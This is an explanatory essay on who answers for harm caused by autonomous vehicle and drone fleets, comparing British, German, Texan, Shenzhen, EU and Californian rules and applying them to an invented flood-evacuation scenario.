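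A replay can also show that several people could each have changed the outcome. If engineers replay the flood auction with a working radio on bus A, bus B goes to point 3 instead of following A to point 1. If they leave the radio broken but have the emergency manager telephone point 3 and redirect a bus, the people there also get a ride. Neither replay shows whether the engineer should have fitted a second radio or the manager should have made the call. An investigator can use the log to prove that nobody telephoned, but has to check job descriptions, contracts and laws to find out whether anyone had a duty to.

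## How the law names someone in advance

A law can name in advance a company or person who will answer for a vehicle, no matter who made the decision. This can spare investigators much of the search for the decision-maker. Parking fines often work this way. The council fines the car's registered keeper and doesn't need to know who parked it.

Naming someone in advance suits fleets because it works even when no one issued the plan. But a law may assign the duties to pay, explain and accept a penalty to different parties, or omit one of those duties. As of December 2026, some of the most detailed rules have also mostly not been put into practice.

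### Britain's two offices

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two roles for Great Britain. Every vehicle that the transport secretary authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times, with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle able to drive safely and legally. For journeys with nobody aboard who could take over, the Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", with general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them. The first role suits the company that develops the driving software, and the second suits a fleet operator. Both require a good reputation and sound finances, which should stop a company from assigning either role to a shell company.

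Traffic law normally punishes the driver. Under the Act, a vehicle driving itself commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would have been an offence, or led to a penalty charge, had a person been in control. Nobody has to prove what this hypothetical person knew or intended. For an infraction, the transport secretary can order the self-driving entity to prevent a repeat, fine it, or make it compensate other road users. Even "inconvenience or annoyance" can justify compensation, so bus passengers stuck for 15 minutes behind an illegally stopped robotaxi might qualify.

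The self-driving entity escapes these sanctions only if the operator's breach of its own duties wholly caused the infraction. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager’s Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a lorry that leaves its depot at 5 a.m. with a sensor covered in road dirt and fails to detect another vehicle properly. The operator should have checked the sensor, but perhaps the software should also have refused to drive. If both failed, the operator is not the whole cause, so the self-driving entity remains answerable for any infraction.

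The duty to explain is strong on paper. The transport secretary can demand documents from either company and summon anyone who does paid work for it, even a person with no other connection to the United Kingdom. A remote assistant in the Philippines could therefore receive a summons, though it might be hard to enforce there. Anyone summoned who refuses to answer without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison. Senator Markey had no such power when seven companies withheld the figure he wanted. But the answers go to the government, and an official who passes them on without legal authority commits an offence, so the public may learn little from them.

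The transport secretary has not yet authorised any vehicle under the Act, and cannot do so until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles and the statement takes effect. In October 2026 the transport department was still analysing responses to its draft and expected to consult on the wider framework around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. A separate permit scheme for passenger services opened on 15 May, but by September no operator in London had completed its first stage, according to Popa (2026) in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*.

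The robotaxis that Uber and the British company Wayve run in London use ordinary minicab licences, and each car has a driver who stays legally responsible even while the software drives. Once the new Act applies in full, a person in that seat will have immunity for offences that result from how an authorised vehicle drives itself, according to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). Passers-by will see no difference. Regulations that the Department for Transport announced in *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) should at least help the person in the seat, because they reserve words such as "driverless" and "self-driving" for authorised or listed vehicles.

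London's transport authority has a decisive say only at the permit stage, when the government needs its consent to issue a passenger permit. The London Assembly Transport Committee, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), wants the whole power moved to the city, after hearing evidence of "disjointed interactions with emergency services". The people who have to deal with a stalled fleet would then issue the permits, but a company operating in ten cities might face ten sets of conditions.

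### A supervisor, an owner or a company

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a human technical supervisor for every vehicle with an autonomous driving function. The supervisor must be able to switch the function off and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, and must contact the passengers if the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition. The supervisor assists the vehicle remotely but does not steer it. The vehicle's keeper, usually the fleet operator, must maintain it and make sure that someone performs the supervisor's tasks.

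Texas has a simpler rule, set by a 2017 law that treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, but only for judging compliance with traffic law. EMS1 reported in June that the state has since added licensing and closer oversight of fleets. The 2017 rule is clear when one company builds the software and runs the cars, but less so when a local partner buys vehicles whose software still belongs to the developer. It also doesn't settle who compensates a victim.

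Shenzhen's 2022 rules require the owner or manager of a fully autonomous vehicle with no driver to compensate the victim if the vehicle causes an accident for which its side is responsible. That company can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect was to blame. The victim can therefore claim from a local firm without having to take part in the two companies' dispute over the software.

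Part 108, which the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025, would do something similar for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The older rules for small drones put a certified remote pilot in command of each flight. Part 108 would move most of that responsibility to the company, which would hold the permit or certificate, put an operations supervisor in overall charge, and use flight coordinators to monitor the aircraft. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's certificate.

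| Rules | Who answers | For what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, first office | the self-driving entity | how the vehicle drives | no vehicle authorised yet |
| Britain, second office | the licensed operator | problems during a journey | detailed rules still to come |
| Germany | a technical supervisor and the vehicle's keeper | approving manoeuvres, upkeep | in force since 2021 |
| Texas | the owner of the driving system | obeying traffic law | in force since 2017 |
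| Shenzhen | the vehicle's owner or manager | compensation | in force since 2022 |
| US drones, Part 108 | the company | the whole operation | proposed in 2025 |

Part 108 seems to make the better choice for a large fleet, because a company can hire more staff, change the software or ground its aircraft, while a coordinator overseeing forty drones can do none of those things. The German rule also has an advantage, since it requires a specific person to be awake and able to switch a vehicle off.

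### Payment without proof of fault

Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer pays if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so an injured cyclist shouldn't have to work out which part of the software was responsible. The insurer can then claim the money from anyone else liable, such as a manufacturer, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new automated and electric vehicles act*. If the vehicle has no insurance, its owner pays. A victim who was partly to blame may receive less.

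Under the 2018 Act, the insurer's payment doesn't change anyone else's liability. The version of the Act in force in 2024 applies this scheme only to vehicles on a government list. If a car drives itself but isn't on the list, ordinary negligence law applies, and somebody has to show who was at fault.

The European Union has rewritten the rules for the other main route, a claim against the manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, whether it runs in the car or on a server, and so does software a company writes for its own use. The manufacturer is also liable for faulty updates under its control and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A bus sold in 2025 stays under the 1985 directive unless a substantial modification makes it legally a new product.

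A victim still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. The defect is the hardest of these to prove when the company has all the data. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose what it holds, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

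These rules weaken the advantage a fleet operator gets from controlling the log, but they cover only injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, not time lost in a traffic jam. A manufacturer can also usually avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time of sale could not have revealed the defect. The maker of Matthias's learning lift would use this defence. It is weaker for the maker of a bus whose radio fails in a flood, because that failure is easy to foresee.

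The directive does not help a victim who blames the fleet operator's bad staffing rather than a defect in the product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have eased such claims by letting courts presume that a person's fault caused what an AI system then did. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national negligence law still applies. The EU has also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include programs that dispatch emergency services. The delay probably affects compensation too, because a breach of those duties might have let a victim use the presumption about broken safety rules.

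### Sanctions on the permit

A regulator can punish a company without waiting for a victim to sue. When a driverless car in California runs a red light, police have no driver to ticket. Under rules the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), they can send the company a Notice of AV Noncompliance. The announcement mentions no fine, but the notice puts the violation on record with the DMV, which controls the company's permit and can now limit its fleet size, speed, territory or the weather conditions in which it operates.

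On 11 November 2026, the California DMV used its power to restrict where driverless cars operate and barred Waymo's from every freeway in the state. Three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to Kelety (2026) in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The DMV called the driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety." Waymo can still serve ordinary streets, as the Los Angeles Times notes in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

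The fleet's repeated behaviour was enough for the DMV to issue the order, without identifying the engineer who had written the faulty rule or showing that anyone had been hurt. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction zone. The order's effect went beyond its text, because Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

It is less certain whether such sanctions make the cars safer. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo had also paused freeway rides that spring and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Lifting the new ban requires evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. LBC's *Transport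 Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the ban was still in place when Britain's transport secretary met the company later in November.

China went further after the Wuhan outage. It stopped issuing new permits nationwide, and shares in several robotaxi companies fell, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses after Baidu Apollo Go*. The Straits Times reported in July that regulators had resumed issuing permits. A general halt made some sense while nobody outside knew the cause, because other companies' cars might have had the same weakness. But it also delayed competitors whose cars had kept running, and it produced no public explanation of the outage, which a permit sanction does not necessarily require.

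### The flood under three sets of rules

Suppose that in the invented flood, bus A's radio is dead, so A and B both drive to point 1, and B knocks down a woman in the crowd. No bus reaches point 3, where the man dies of cold. One private company runs the buses, which have every authorisation they need. For Germany, assume at first that a supervisor outside the flooded district is still in contact with B.

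| | Britain | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the woman | B's insurer | B's keeper, normally through its insurer | the bus company or manufacturer, if she proves negligence or a defect |
| Who pays the man's family | anyone they can prove neglected a duty to him | the same | the same |
| Who must explain | both designated companies, to the transport secretary | the keeper, who must store the data, to the federal vehicle authority | the permit holder, to the DMV, and to a court if someone sues |
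| Who can be punished | both companies, and some individuals for false or withheld information | the keeper and the supervisor, for breaches of their own duties | the permit holder, through its permit |

The woman does best in Britain and Germany, where she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A German keeper can refuse to pay if force majeure caused the accident, but courts read that exception narrowly, and the flood did not make B hit her. In California she can choose whom to sue, but she would probably wait longer.

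The man's family would have a weak claim everywhere. Schemes that pay without proof of fault apply when a vehicle causes an accident, and no vehicle came near him. Driving carefully to the wrong stop is not a traffic infraction either. English law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, so his family would have to show that the bus company had taken on such a duty, perhaps through its contract with the city. The rules that name a responsible party in advance mostly concern what vehicles do on the road. They name nobody for deaths in places a fleet fails to reach, which may be most of the deaths in an evacuation.

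A city could fix this through its contract with the bus company. The contract could make the company responsible for every pick-up point on a list, require it to pay a fixed sum if people there get no transport, and have it name the employee who checks. The company would want a higher fee for taking on that risk.

Germany's rules would also change the story, because they require an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the supervisor breaks. With the operations centre out of power and no second centre, all three buses would stop and there would be no auction. The law thus rules out a plan that no person issued, but it would also leave people at all three points without a ride. A legislator who wants a human in charge at all times ought to plan for times when that human can't be reached, for instance by requiring a second control centre in another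 region.

### Several fleets and one harm

When two fleets contribute to an accident, a victim's best protection is the right to claim full compensation from one of them. Britain's 2018 scheme in effect provides this right, because an accident "caused by" an automated vehicle includes one that it only partly caused. The vehicle's insurer pays the victim and then claims from the others responsible. The new EU directive likewise makes manufacturers jointly liable, and none of them can reduce what it owes a blameless victim because a third party also contributed to the damage.

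In California, a victim can usually collect the full amount of lost income and medical costs from any of the defendants, but each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for grief and pain. Suppose a court sets a family's loss at $1 million in income and $1 million in grief, and assigns 50 percent of the fault to a metro, 30 percent to a bus company and 20 percent to a private rescue service. If the metro and the bus company are bankrupt, the rescue service pays $1.2 million and the family loses the other $800,000.

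But a court has to find fault or a defect before it can divide liability. In the flood, the metro, the rescue service and the bus company each had a reasonable rule. If none of them was negligent, there is no fault to divide. The EU directive may offer a narrow route to liability, because a court judging whether a product is defective must consider how it can be expected to interact with products used alongside it. No court has yet decided whether a metro and another organisation's drones are "used alongside" each other.

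### Officials who cannot be sued

The people best placed to ask how the three systems would behave together are city employees, who are difficult to sue. California law protects public employees when they exercise discretion. The state's Emergency Services Act gives public bodies similar protection in an emergency, even for failing to perform a discretionary duty. An emergency manager who never tested the buses or never sent a geofence would probably have a good defence.

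There are sound reasons for this. An official who fears a lawsuit may wait for a lawyer's advice during a flood, and judges are poorly placed to decide how a city should have divided its money between drills and pumps. But the company pays for its share of a bad plan, while the authority that approved it may pay nothing. The new California rules also let public bodies and universities run small driverless buses, so the authority and the fleet operator may soon be the same organisation.

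Under English law, a fire brigade doesn't owe compensation just for failing to turn up, but it does if it makes matters worse. One brigade was held liable in the 1990s after an officer ordered a building's sprinklers turned off. The same logic could have the odd effect of putting an official who sends a crowd to point 3 at greater legal risk than a colleague who does nothing. In Germany the state normally pays in place of the official, but if the official was merely negligent, it can require the victim to seek compensation from any other available source first.

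Immunity from a lawsuit leaves accountability in place, and an official can still lose her job after an inquiry.

### Crimes of driving and crimes of silence

Serious crimes generally require a guilty mind or gross carelessness, and designating someone in advance doesn't establish either. Britain can convict a company of corporate manslaughter, but only if the way its senior managers ran it played a substantial part in a gross breach of its duty. Germany can fine companies but doesn't convict them of crimes, so its prosecutors have to look for a person, and the technical supervisor is the easiest to find.

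After the fatal Uber crash of 2018, for example, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes it a crime for a company to give the government false or incomplete information about safety. A prosecutor doesn't have to reconstruct why the car drove as it did, but needs the test report that the company had and the version it sent to the minister. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of a certain kind of dangerous incident, such an incident then happens, and somebody dies or is seriously injured.

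Cruise's omission of the dragging from its first reports would fit the basic offence well. The aggravated offence would need a later victim, because the omission must come before the incident. The Act defines safety in terms of how a vehicle travels, so a company that concealed how its buses divide up pick-up points might not be concealing anything about "safety".

### When the named person is the wrong one

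One objection to naming somebody in advance is that a company will choose someone it is willing to lose. A legal title could make the moral crumple zone a formal role. The British Act, for example, lets the government require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it supplies. If the company then commits one of the information offences, that individual commits it too, unless she can prove that she took all reasonable precautions.

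The company has a similar defence, but a court ignores it when deciding whether she is guilty. The court could therefore acquit a company that had been careful and still convict the employee who couldn't prove that she had been. A compliance officer in her position carries a heavier burden of proof than the chief executive, who, like any senior manager, is guilty only if he consented to the offence or connived in it.

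The arrangement still has some merit. She has to agree to the nomination, and she answers only for information, not for crashes. Because she risks prison by signing carelessly, she has a reason to ask for the test results, and because the company needs her signature, she has some leverage to get them. In most criminal proceedings, prosecutors also can't use her compelled statements to investigators against her, so she can speak fairly freely about what went wrong. But the arrangement depends on her being able to refuse to sign and keep her job, and the Act has no rule about that.

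The objection has much less force against a company. A firm that pays because the law requires it isn't admitting fault, and it can spread the cost over millions of rides. It also has the money to pay, access to the records and the power to change or stop the fleet, all of which a fair designation should require. The German supervisor can stop one vehicle, as long as the link works. Germany at least requires the vehicle's keeper to insure her, so she shouldn't lose her house over a mistake in an emergency.

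A designation can also end the search for the cause too soon. Once an insurer has paid, the victim may have no reason to keep asking questions, and the company has strong reasons not to answer them. The insurer's right to recover its money helps, because an insurer that has paid two million pounds will want to know whether the radio was defective. But it may well settle with the manufacturer in private, and then the next city to buy the same buses won't learn what went wrong.
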